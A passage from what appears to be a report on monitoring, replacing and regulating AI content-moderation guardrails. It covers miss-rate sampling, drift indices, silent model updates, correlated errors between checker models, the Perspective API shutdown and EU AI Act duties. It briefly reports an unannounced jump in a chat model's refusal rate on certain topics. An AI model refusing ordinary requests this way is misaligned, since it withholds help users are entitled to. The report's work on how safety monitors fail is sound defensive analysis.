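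Knowing which kinds of training data were scarce could reduce this work. Suppose the languages that the maker lists as having few training examples account for 5% of the traffic and 60% of the misses. About 49,000 of the passed prompts would then be in those languages, and 600 of them would be harmful. Reviewers would find 30 misses after reading about 2,500 of these prompts, a twelfth of the original number. They would still need a smaller random sample from the rest of the traffic, in case most misses occur outside the listed languages. To estimate total misses, the deployer multiplies the miss rate in each group by the number of passed prompts in that group and adds the results. Pooling the samples without this weighting would overstate the guardrail's miss rate.

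The saving depends on how concentrated the misses are, and the 60% here is an assumption. A deployer without documentation can look for weak spots by sampling several groups in turn, but reading 2,500 prompts in each of ten languages means reading 25,000 prompts, nearly as many as in the random review. That search would also cover only language. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), participants said that moderation models also need to understand cultural context and the coded vocabulary of particular communities. Each of these is another way to divide the traffic, and few deployers have the resources to try them all.

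### Drift needs something to measure from

Drift alarms compare live traffic with a reference. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides the traffic into groups and compares their shares:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share).

Suppose 95% of the reference is in English and 5% in other languages, while live traffic is 70% English. The calculation is

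(0.70 − 0.95) × ln(0.70 / 0.95) + (0.30 − 0.05) × ln(0.30 / 0.05) = 0.08 + 0.45,

or about 0.52 before rounding. By a customary rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 calls for action. Most of the total comes from the other languages, whose share is six times as large as in the reference.

The 95% matches the figure Markov and colleagues reported in 2022 for an early version of OpenAI's moderation model, so a deployer of that version could have done this calculation. OpenAI gives no language shares for the current model, so its deployers can't do the same.

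Many deployers would instead use their own traffic at launch as the reference. This works well for detecting change since launch, but deployers can't use it to detect a mismatch with the training data that existed from the start. If the traffic was 72% English at launch and is 70% English now, the index is about 0.002, which is too low to trigger an alarm. The same traffic still has an index of 0.52 when measured against the training data.

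Even with a good reference, the index measures a difference in composition, not a loss of accuracy. A guardrail built on a multilingual base model may handle a language well even if it was trained on few safety examples in that language. The index also depends on how languages are grouped. If all languages other than English form one group, a shift from French to Thai does not change it. A maker's test results for each language would therefore be more useful than the language shares alone.

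A deployer can also calculate the index on the guardrail's scores by dividing them into ranges. The deployer needs no information from the maker to do this, but cannot tell from the index whether the traffic or the guardrail has changed.

### The model can change without notice

A deployer of OpenAI's service can select the guardrail by the name "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which identifies one dated version, or "omni-moderation-latest", an alias for whichever version is current. OpenAI uses the alias in all its code examples. According to the guide, the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide does not explain how a deployer will know when recalibration is needed.

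Suppose a deployer blocks everything that scores above 0.7. A borderline threat scores 0.74 under one version and 0.66 under the next, so it now gets through even though the deployer changed nothing. If the new version gives lower scores in general, the flag count falls on the day of the update, and the deployer could mistake the drop for better behavior by users. OpenAI suggests using the scores to send messages to human reviewers, so a shift in scores also changes which messages they see.

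Logs may not show the cause of a sudden drop. In the guide's example response from the service, the model-name field contains the alias, not the dated version. A deployer who logs that field would find the same name before and after the drop.

A deployer can compensate for missing documentation by sending the guardrail a fixed set of messages at regular intervals. If the scores on this set change, the guardrail has changed. If only the scores on live traffic change, the traffic has probably changed. After an update, the deployer can use labelled messages from the set to choose a threshold that restores the old false positive rate, and should start a new trend line.

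Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, show how little such a check can cost. They sent the single letter "x" to general language models every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over two periods and calculated

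S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability before − average log probability after|,

where n is the number of tokens compared. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, their test shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time. In trials on models that they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices of GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year.

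They then watched 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Hosts of such models made up most of the sample, but this explains only part of the difference. The figures for each provider work out to about one suspected change per endpoint per year for those hosts, and about one every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

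None of the monitored endpoints is identified as a guardrail, and a change in hardware or software can trigger the same alarm as a new model. The results still matter to a deployer who rents an open-weight guardrail from a hosting company, because the host may change the model or how it is served even though the weights are public. A deployer can apply the same statistic to the category scores that a moderation service returns. If a service returns only labels, the most useful test messages are those close to the decision boundary, because a small change is most likely to flip their labels. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses this idea for general language models and reports that its method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

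The best direct evidence on a guardrail is reassuring. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation service every week in the summer of 2025. They report that the service stayed constant between public updates, but that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's chat models did not. In one unannounced change, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks, although with about ten pages per topic this is only a few more refusals.

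Data from Dai and colleagues also suggest how much an announced update can change verdicts. The moderation service gave inconsistent verdicts on 92 of the pages. Since they included results from an older version and found the newer one stable, the switch between versions probably caused most of these reversals. The service flagged only about 75 pages in an average week, so the switch may have changed more verdicts than that. A deployer comparing only the total number of flags could have missed most of these changes.

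### A second model may miss the same things

Some deployers cannot review live messages because contracts or privacy policies forbid people to read them, as *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out. These deployers can see what the guardrail decided but not whether it was right. The three researchers work at Microsoft, which sells guardrails under such conditions, and they tested whether a second model could check the guardrail's decisions.

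In one test, three guardrails screened 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks on AI systems and harmless text. On average, Granite Guardian 3.1 missed 59% of the items it should have flagged, gpt-oss-safeguard 49% and Qwen3Guard 46%. These rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic, because many of the items were attacks hidden in documents or emails, which not all guardrails are built to catch. A checker received a message, the guardrail's verdict and ten labelled examples from other datasets, and had to judge whether the verdict was correct.

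With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the results were useful but uneven. Trusting every Granite Guardian verdict would have been right 58% of the time, while the best checker was right 84% of the time about whether a verdict was correct. For Qwen3Guard the improvement was smaller, from 68% to 79%, and that checker did better than trusting every verdict on only six of the 13 datasets. It found about 61% of Qwen3Guard's errors but also doubted between an eighth and a fifth of the correct verdicts, by a rough calculation from the published averages. At a million messages a day, almost all judged correctly, that would produce well over 100,000 false alerts daily.

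Faulkner and colleagues conclude that such checkers are better at ranking verdicts by how doubtful they are than at estimating how often the guardrail errs. For the checkers that gave probabilities, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 points on average. The ranking is still useful because a deployer can send the most doubtful verdicts to a stronger model. Most of this benefit was lost when privacy rules kept even the checker from reading the text and it had only a scrambled numerical representation. In that case, if the deployer accepted a 10% error rate, the checker could clear 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two guardrails'.

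Training documentation matters because the checker learns from public datasets how reliable the guardrail is. If the maker trained the guardrail on some of those datasets, it will do better on them than on live traffic, and the checker will overestimate its reliability. Faulkner and colleagues kept each test dataset out of the checker's examples, but they could not ensure that the guardrails had not already been trained on it.

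The checker may also share the guardrail's blind spots. In the example of a million prompts, suppose the checker also has a recall of 80%. If its misses are independent of the guardrail's, it will catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful prompts that the guardrail let through. If the misses are correlated, the share of harmful prompts that both models miss is

m₁m₂ + φ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)],

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With both miss rates at 0.2 and φ at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Both models then miss 600 of the 5,000 harmful prompts, and the checker catches only 400 of the guardrail's 1,000 misses.

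The correlation also makes the deployer underestimate how many harmful prompts a guardrail misses, and the error grows as the two models become more alike. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and a deployer can do the same with two guardrails. If each model catches 4,000 harmful prompts a day, confirmed by people, and the misses are independent, 3,200 prompts appear in both sets. The estimated total is then 4,000 × 4,000 / 3,200 = 5,000, which is correct. With the correlated misses, 3,600 appear in both sets and the estimate falls to 4,444. The deployer would conclude that each guardrail misses 444 harmful prompts a day when it misses 1,000.

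Research on language models in general suggests that such correlations are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so choosing the most accurate checker available does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found shared errors among models that judge other models' answers, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated.

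A deployer who knows a guardrail's lineage can avoid the most obvious overlaps between the guardrail and the model used to check it. Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard, so another Qwen model is a questionable choice to check it. GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data, so a GPT-4 checker might approve mistakes that WildGuard learned from those labels. These overlaps are reasons for suspicion, but the evidence that shared training is the main cause of correlated errors is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two different kinds of judge and could not separate shared training from other explanations, such as disagreement among the human raters. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the two safeguards with the most strongly correlated failures had been trained on the same data, but their correlation was only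 slightly higher than expected without a special link between them.

The results of Faulkner and colleagues allow a rough test of this on guardrails. One of their checkers, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, told right verdicts from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.74 for the other two guardrails and 0.65 for Qwen3Guard. The Llama-based checker fell further, from about 0.69 to 0.55. Qwen3Guard's errors therefore seem to be harder for most models to spot, not just those from the same family.

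A deployer can directly measure how much a checker's misses overlap with the guardrail's by testing the checker on harmful messages that the guardrail is known to have missed. This is better evidence than the models' lineage, but collecting those messages takes a lot of work. Lineage is most useful when the deployer has to pick a checker before collecting them.

### Finding the cause of an incident

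When a guardrail lets a harmful message through or blocks a harmless one, the right fix depends on the cause. The cause may be a badly set threshold, a gap in the training data, or a labeling rule that differs from the deployer's policy. If the labeling rule differs, the deployer may have to add a rule of its own or use another guardrail for that category.

Suppose a pharmacy's guardrail passes a question in Tagalog about the lethal dose of a painkiller. The deployer can check the score first. A score just below the threshold suggests a threshold problem. If the score is close to zero, the deployer can test an English translation of the question. If the guardrail flags the English version, it probably handles Tagalog poorly. If it passes both, the training data may have contained few questions about overdoses, or the labellers may have treated questions about doses as harmless medical information.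 The deployer cannot distinguish these two explanations from the guardrail's outputs alone, but the labelling instructions or a count of similar training examples would help.

If the deployer guesses wrong and lowers the threshold until the question is caught, the false positive rate may rise. An increase from 1% to 2% would make a service with a million prompts a day wrongly flag almost 10,000 more of them daily. Similar questions in other languages may still pass.

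Blocked messages raise the same difficulty. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged a biographical text about Joe Biden's family that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags in their data. OpenAI's guide defines violence as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which covers the accident. Dai and colleagues also cite another OpenAI description, under which neutral depictions of violence in context are acceptable. The flag was therefore correct under the guide's wording but a mistake under the other description. A deployer handling an appeal would need to know which rule the labellers followed.

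### What practitioners report

No published survey or interview study appears to measure how missing guardrail documentation affects monitoring, so this section infers the harm from how monitoring works. Some parts of that argument are better supported than others. The point about base rates is arithmetic, and researchers have measured unannounced changes and shared errors in general language models. But nobody seems to have compared deployers who had a training record with deployers who did not, either on how many misses they found or on how long their investigations took. The Columbia Convening's remark that monitoring tools are scarce does not show what effect missing documentation has.

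The closest evidence comes from another field, safety-critical machine learning. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work in that field, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. A runtime monitor is software that watches a model in operation and warns when its behaviour may be unsafe. Four interviewees said they could see only what went into a model and what came out. One, who tests automated driving functions, said they could not tell whether an error came from classification, planning or execution because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us".

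Heyn and colleagues concluded that intellectual property protection was one cause of the difficulty, and recommended avoiding restrictive forms of protection. They knew of no study on how such protection affects monitoring. The complaint about the supplier comes from a single interviewee and concerns the inner workings of a model more than its training data. But it shows that tracing an error to its cause has been a problem in practice, in an industry whose safety rules are much older than those for chatbots.

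More recent interviews give less support to the idea that documentation is a pressing concern. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch computer networks for attacks. They asked about language models used as assistants, not about guardrails, but security work and guardrail work both involve finding rare harm among mostly harmless activity. The interviewees worried most about relying too much on a model and missing a real attack. Many also wanted reasons and sources they could check.

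The interviewees mostly spoke of training data as something beyond their control. One engineer feared that a model might favour common threats and overlook rare ones, but said "it's really not up to us", since the data belong to the company that provides the model. They showed little interest in bias or model drift, and most considered drift manageable. A few suggested having a second model check the first, largely as an idea for the future.

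About half of the security experts interviewed by Thurner and colleagues blamed wrong answers on missing context about their own systems and customers, which their organisations had failed to supply. One model kept reporting a company's nightly backups as suspicious because nobody had given it information about the backups. A training record from the maker would not have prevented that. Thurner and colleagues caution that the interviewees may have misjudged the causes because they are not experts in language models.

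## What goes wrong when a guardrail has to be replaced?

Deployers sometimes replace a guardrail because monitoring has revealed a fault that no change of threshold can fix. They also switch when a better or cheaper model appears, when they start serving users in another language, or when a new law covers content outside the old harm categories. Sometimes they have to switch because the maker shuts the service down.

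### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, and the New York Times was able to triple the number of articles open to comments. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until 31 December 2026, citing progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It took requests for access or a higher quota until February 2026, so users had at least ten months' warning. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective without naming any.

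Jigsaw also states that it publicly shared its training data, which is true of part of the data. Jigsaw's *Research* describes a public competition based on about two million comments from Civil Comments. But Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that the version they introduced was trained on 38 million proprietary records. These come from live traffic, translated into several languages and labelled by people, and most are in English. The paper gives separate test results for 12 languages, and the larger of the two new models did worst in Indonesian. An Indonesian newspaper can therefore see that the old guardrail was a poor standard for its language, but it cannot search the records to find out why.

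Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave the discussion, but the annotators' instructions let them apply the label if either condition held. A deployer who copies the public definition into the requirements for a substitute would therefore be asking for a narrower concept of toxicity than the one Perspective learned.

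The review is mainly about researchers, but deployers used the same model. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually easy to see because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

### A change of version at OpenAI

OpenAI released its omni-moderation model in September 2024 and kept the older text-moderation models running for another year. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified users of the older models on 28 April 2025 and shut the models down on 27 October. It also removed the alias "text-moderation-latest", so even deployers who had asked for the latest version had to change the model name in their code.

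That was nearly all the technical work. On 4 December 2025, 38 days after the shutdown, toddviola (2025) posted a 439-byte patch for a module that connects Drupal websites to OpenAI, and reported that it worked on one site. A site that still requested the old model between the shutdown and the patch would have received no verdicts, and whether it then published everything or nothing depended on how its code handled errors.

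OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced an upgrade that changed the model's behaviour much more than the code. It added two categories, both for advice on wrongdoing, and recalibrated the scores. On an internal test in 40 languages, the new model did 42% better overall and improved in 98% of the languages, or 39 of the 40. The text of the post doesn't name the exception. Telugu improved the most, by a factor of 6.4, so a deployer with many Telugu-speaking users should have expected different flags from the first day. The post's only explanation for the gains is the new base model, GPT-4o.

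A new version can also perform worse for some users. In Meta's in-house comparison, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4's recall was 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's in English, at 69%, but 2 points lower in other languages, at 43%. The figure for other languages is an average over seven of them, so a deployer with Italian-speaking users cannot tell from it whether recall in Italian rose or fell.

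### Mapping the old harm categories to the new

Deployers often attach a different action to each category, such as deleting a message, holding it for review or showing a helpline number. When they switch guardrails, they therefore have to work out which new category replaces each old one. The table shows these replacements for a move from Perspective to OpenAI's current model. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists the attributes that Perspective scores, and *perspective package*, the documentation for a tool for using the service, defines most of them.

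| Perspective | Closest OpenAI category | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Harassment | Rudeness with no target may fit no category |
| Severe toxicity | None | OpenAI has no separate grade for extreme cases |
| Insult | Harassment | A mild insult may fall short of harassment |
| Profanity | None | Swearing alone is not a category |
| Identity attack | Hate | OpenAI lists eight protected characteristics, and age is not among them |
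| Threat | Threatening harassment or threatening hate | One category becomes two, depending on the target |
| Sexually explicit | Sexual | OpenAI excludes sex education and wellness |

OpenAI also has categories that Perspective lacks, including self-harm and violence. A newspaper that acted on OpenAI's overall flag would start blocking comments for reasons it had not chosen. The violence category covers any content that depicts death or injury, and newspaper readers discuss wars and accidents every day. Meanwhile, comments that merely contain swear words could get through.

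Llama Guard 4 would cause different problems. Meta defines the model's violent crimes category as covering only responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes, so a neutral account of an accident should pass. But the model has no general harassment category, so abuse of chess players, which OpenAI would class as harassment, fits none of its 14 categories unless it also involves something like a threat or defamation.

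A replacement guardrail can define its categories almost exactly as the old one did and still behave differently. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines "Toxic", "Insult" and "Profanity" in almost the same words as Perspective. In the 2025 audit *Lost in Moderation*, Google's service flagged far more harmless posts than Perspective, and Perspective missed far more implicit hate than Google's service. Different thresholds may explain part of this, but a deployer who compared only the definitions would have expected the two services to behave similarly.

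*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* reports the mapping problem on a larger scale. Its combined benchmark, GuardZoo, uses a new list of 15 categories. Translating the old labels directly introduced mismatch and noise, so three language models relabelled the samples. The models failed to agree on 38% of them.

The same researchers tested how well existing guardrails could use the new list. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80.2 for recognising unsafe samples but averaged only 26.6 for naming the right categories. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 69.9 and 3.9 respectively. Further training on the new categories raised Qwen3Guard's category score to 70.5, but it reached only 19.2 on two datasets held out of the training. A deployer who only blocks or passes messages may be able to tolerate wrong category names, but one who shows a helpline number after every self-harm flag needs the category to be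 right.

### Resetting the thresholds

Two guardrails can return the same score and mean different things by it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, whereas OpenAI intends its scores to reflect the actual likelihood of a violation. Suppose that a Perspective score s were an exact probability for the balanced dataset. On a site where a share π of all comments is toxic, the corresponding probability would be

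p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

With s = 0.9 and π = 0.05, the formula gives 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32. A deployer who kept the old threshold of 0.9 for a model that returns p would let through every comment with a Perspective score between 0.9 and about 0.994. Real models also disagree about what is harmful, so the formula cannot be used to set the new threshold, but it shows how far off the old one could be.

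The documentation of Perspective's scores was ambiguous. According to an apparent copy of Jigsaw's developer pages in ModsysML's *Google*, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic, which is not the same as a probability on a balanced dataset.

The safest way to set the new threshold is to use labelled messages from the deployer's own traffic. A quicker method is to adjust it until the new model flags as many messages as the old one did. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the new model may flag quite different messages.

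### Running both models side by side

Before switching, the deployer can run both models on the same traffic and let only the old one decide what users see. Suppose both models judge 10,000 prompts.

| | New model flags | New model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model flags | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Old model passes | 200 | 9,600 | 9,800 |
| Total | 350 | 9,650 | 10,000 |

Staff label the 250 prompts on which the models disagree. They find that 30 of the 50 flagged only by the old model are harmful, as are 80 of the 200 flagged only by the new one. The new model therefore catches 50 more harmful prompts and raises 100 more false alarms. The other 9,750 prompts don't affect this comparison, because both models treated them alike.

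A new model that is better overall can still miss serious prompts that the old model caught. If most of the 30 harmful prompts that only the old model caught are about suicide, the deployer has reason to keep the old model for that category or to add a rule.

The old and new models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to how they judge harm. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. A new model that processed the whole of a long comment would catch a threat at the end that Perspective missed. A deployer who didn't know about the limit might conclude that the new model was much better at recognising threats.

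The harmful prompts that both models missed are still among the 9,600, and staff can't tell from the disagreements how many there are. Suppose staff also label the 150 prompts that both models flagged and find 120 harmful. The old model would then have caught 150 harmful prompts and the new one 200. The table shows two situations that would produce these results.

| | Misses are independent | Misses are correlated (φ = 0.4) |
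|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that both miss | 20 | 120 |
| Recall of the old model | 60% | 43% |
| Recall of the new model | 80% | 57% |

Information about training helps a deployer judge whether a replacement is likely to share the old guardrail's blind spots. Detoxify, an open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective, was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so a deployer who moves from one to the other should suspect that they share blind spots. Llama Guard 4 likewise reuses training data from Llama Guard 3. A deployer who moves from Perspective to OpenAI cannot judge how likely shared blind spots are. OpenAI lists publicly available information among its training sources, which could include Jigsaw's public datasets, but it does not say whether it used them.

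The deployer can check whether the misses are correlated by reading a random sample of the 9,600 prompts. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two harmful prompts if the misses were independent and 12 or 13 if they were correlated as in the table. Reading 1,000 prompts at 30 seconds each takes about eight hours.

A substitute that learned from the same data as the original guardrail also has an advantage, because it will probably make more of the same decisions and users will notice less change. Detoxify may suit a deployer who wants continuity when replacing Perspective, if seven languages are enough instead of Perspective's 18.

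A side-by-side test requires the old model to still be running. Once Jigsaw shuts Perspective down, deployers can compare a new guardrail only with Perspective scores saved beforehand. At the default limit of one query per second, scoring 10,000 comments takes less than three hours, but scoring an archive of five million takes 58 days, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for a higher quota in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Any deployer can use these as a fixed reference, though they aren't based on its own traffic.

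A deployer who treats the old guardrail's saved scores as correct answers will choose the substitute that best copies its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues describe this problem in research, where people used Perspective to label training data and then to grade the models trained on those labels. They recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible.

In this example, flags rise from 200 to 350 per 10,000 prompts on the day of the switch, although users behave as before. The deployer needs enough reviewers to handle the increase. Keeping the old model available for a few weeks also helps in case the new one fails badly. This is easy with downloaded weights and impossible after a hosted service has closed. The labelled disagreements are worth keeping as a test for the next replacement.

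### A common interface does not make guardrails interchangeable

Some software makes replacing a guardrail look simpler than it is. Mozilla.ai's interface lets a deployer call different guardrails and receive their verdicts in the same format. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of its documentation, defines the score for OpenAI's model as the highest probability in any category. For *Llama Guard*, the interface returns no score. A rule such as "hold anything above 0.7 for review" therefore stops working when a deployer moves from OpenAI to Llama Guard.

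That kind of fault shows up quickly in testing. A change in what counts as harm is easier to overlook. The field that marks a message as acceptable now reflects another company's definition, so the program may run without errors but block different people than before.

### Dependence on one maker

A deployer who cannot say what a guardrail covers will struggle to specify a replacement. If a newspaper's only written rule is to hold comments that Perspective scores above 0.8, it has no usable comment policy once the service shuts down. Other suppliers cannot build a replacement that applies the same rule, because they have neither the model nor most of its training data.

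What the rule meant in practice changed even while Perspective was running. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts almost in half. A newspaper looking for a model that behaves like Perspective would first have to choose which version to match.

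Researchers who relied on the service had a similar problem. Some used its toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without saying that these differ from toxicity. When the score was used to identify uncivil tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human judgements. It is unknown how many deployers made the same mistake, but they had the same score and short definitions to work from.

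Some deployers also have fewer substitutes to choose from than others. Llama Guard 4 supports seven of Perspective's 18 languages. NVIDIA's llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 supports nine languages, eight of which Perspective also covers. Neither model supports Czech, Polish or Swedish. Qwen3Guard covers many more languages, but a Czech newspaper would have to test how well it handles Czech, since nearly all of its training data is in thirteen languages.

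Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions, which they believe would cost very little. Jigsaw could also hand the project to an organisation that can maintain it, as Meta did with its testing platform Dynabench, which it transferred to MLCommons in 2022. User privacy is a reason to withhold comments taken from live traffic, but not the annotation guidelines, which would help former users write down what they had been relying on.

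Hartmann and colleagues also warn that moving to OpenAI's moderation service recreates the old dependence, because it too is free, has a fixed list of categories and belongs to one company. Choosing a dated version of the model protects deployers from unannounced changes only until OpenAI retires that version. For generally available models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retirement, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown.

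Deployers can reduce this dependence without a maker's help by writing their own policy and keeping a private set of labelled messages. Together these describe what they need in terms that any supplier can test against. Deployers have to prepare both while the old guardrail is still running, because they may notice some of the behaviour they rely on, such as Perspective's sensitivity to swearing, only when a second model lacks it.

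## What documentation does the law require for guardrail models?

A deployer can write its own policy and collect its own test messages, but only the maker can supply a record of how the guardrail was trained. The two most prominent laws on disclosing AI training data are the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013. Neither has a documentation rule specifically for guardrails, so deployers have to work out whether the general rules cover guardrails.

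| Rule | Does it reach a guardrail? | What the company must disclose | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Only if the guardrail is a general-purpose model | Capabilities, limits and data; a summary of training content | Companies that build the model into AI systems; the public gets the summary | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| AI Act, Article 13 | As part of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known limits | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
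| AI Act, Article 25(4) | As a component of a high-risk system, with an open-source exemption | What the system's provider needs to comply with the Act | The system's provider | Same dates as Article 13 |
| California AB 2013 | Only if it is generative and available to the public; some security tools are exempt | A high-level summary of training data | The public | 1 January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI model or system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system. A company that builds a help desk from a language model and a guardrail is therefore usually the provider of that system, even though it only deploys the guardrail. Below, "system provider" means such a company.

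### When is a guardrail a general-purpose model?

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's page *Article 53*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, these providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that plan to build it into an AI system, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

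The model's provider must give system providers enough information to have "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the type and provenance of the training data and how the data were curated. That would answer several of a deployer's questions, although the model's provider can still protect trade secrets.

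Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if its training fell below the threshold.

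A small classifier that returns only a score for each harm category falls outside the test because it does not generate language. OpenAI's moderation model, as customers receive it, also seems to fall outside the test, even though it is built on GPT-4o.

Guardrails that write their verdicts as text are harder to classify. A common estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

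Training a base model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, seven times the threshold. A guardrail built on it would meet the test if the base model's training counts.

The exception for narrow models probably still excludes most of these guardrails. One of the Commission's examples is a model that transcribes speech. It generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. A guardrail that can only label messages "safe" or "unsafe" probably isn't general-purpose either.

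However, safety training may not remove the base model's other abilities. In Young's tests, two guardrails sometimes answered the user instead of judging the prompt, which shows that some general ability remains but not that the models are competent at a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes closer to that, because it applies any written policy and explains its reasoning. The guidelines do not settle such cases and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

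A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model could also become a provider. The Commission sets a high threshold, at more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a maker fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples of 500 tokens each, roughly the number of examples used for Qwen3Guard, it would train on 600 million tokens, or one 25,000th of the original training tokens.

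The threshold excludes almost any guardrail made by modifying another company's model, such as WildGuard, which is built on a Mistral model. This is unfortunate for deployers, who most need to know about the changes and the new training data, the only things a company above the threshold has to document. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI built guardrails on their own models, so a rule for companies that modify other companies' models doesn't clearly apply to them.

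If Article 53 does not cover the guardrail, it will often still cover the guardrail's base model. A deployer could then read a public summary of the content used to train the base model. But a summary of those 15 trillion tokens of general text would not cover the 600 million tokens from which the guardrail learned what to flag.

Even a guardrail that counts as general-purpose may come with little documentation if its weights are open. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the duties to inform authorities and system providers, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, a model must have public weights, architecture and usage information, and a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute it. The model's provider must still publish a training summary.

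The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama Guard 4 dates from April 2025, so Meta has until the 2027 deadline if the model counts as general-purpose and was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### Guardrails in high-risk systems

Articles 13 and 25 can apply to a guardrail even if it is not a general-purpose model, but mainly when it is part of a high-risk system. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. Neither annex would normally cover a guardrail on a shop's help desk.

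A guardrail could also be high-risk in its own right as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined this term to cover a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A filter that blocks advice on self-harm seems to fit this definition. But under the Annex I route, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment. The same filter could therefore be high-risk in a diagnostic device but not on a shop's website.

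Providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's page *Article 13* lists what these must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. "When appropriate", the instructions also cover performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data.

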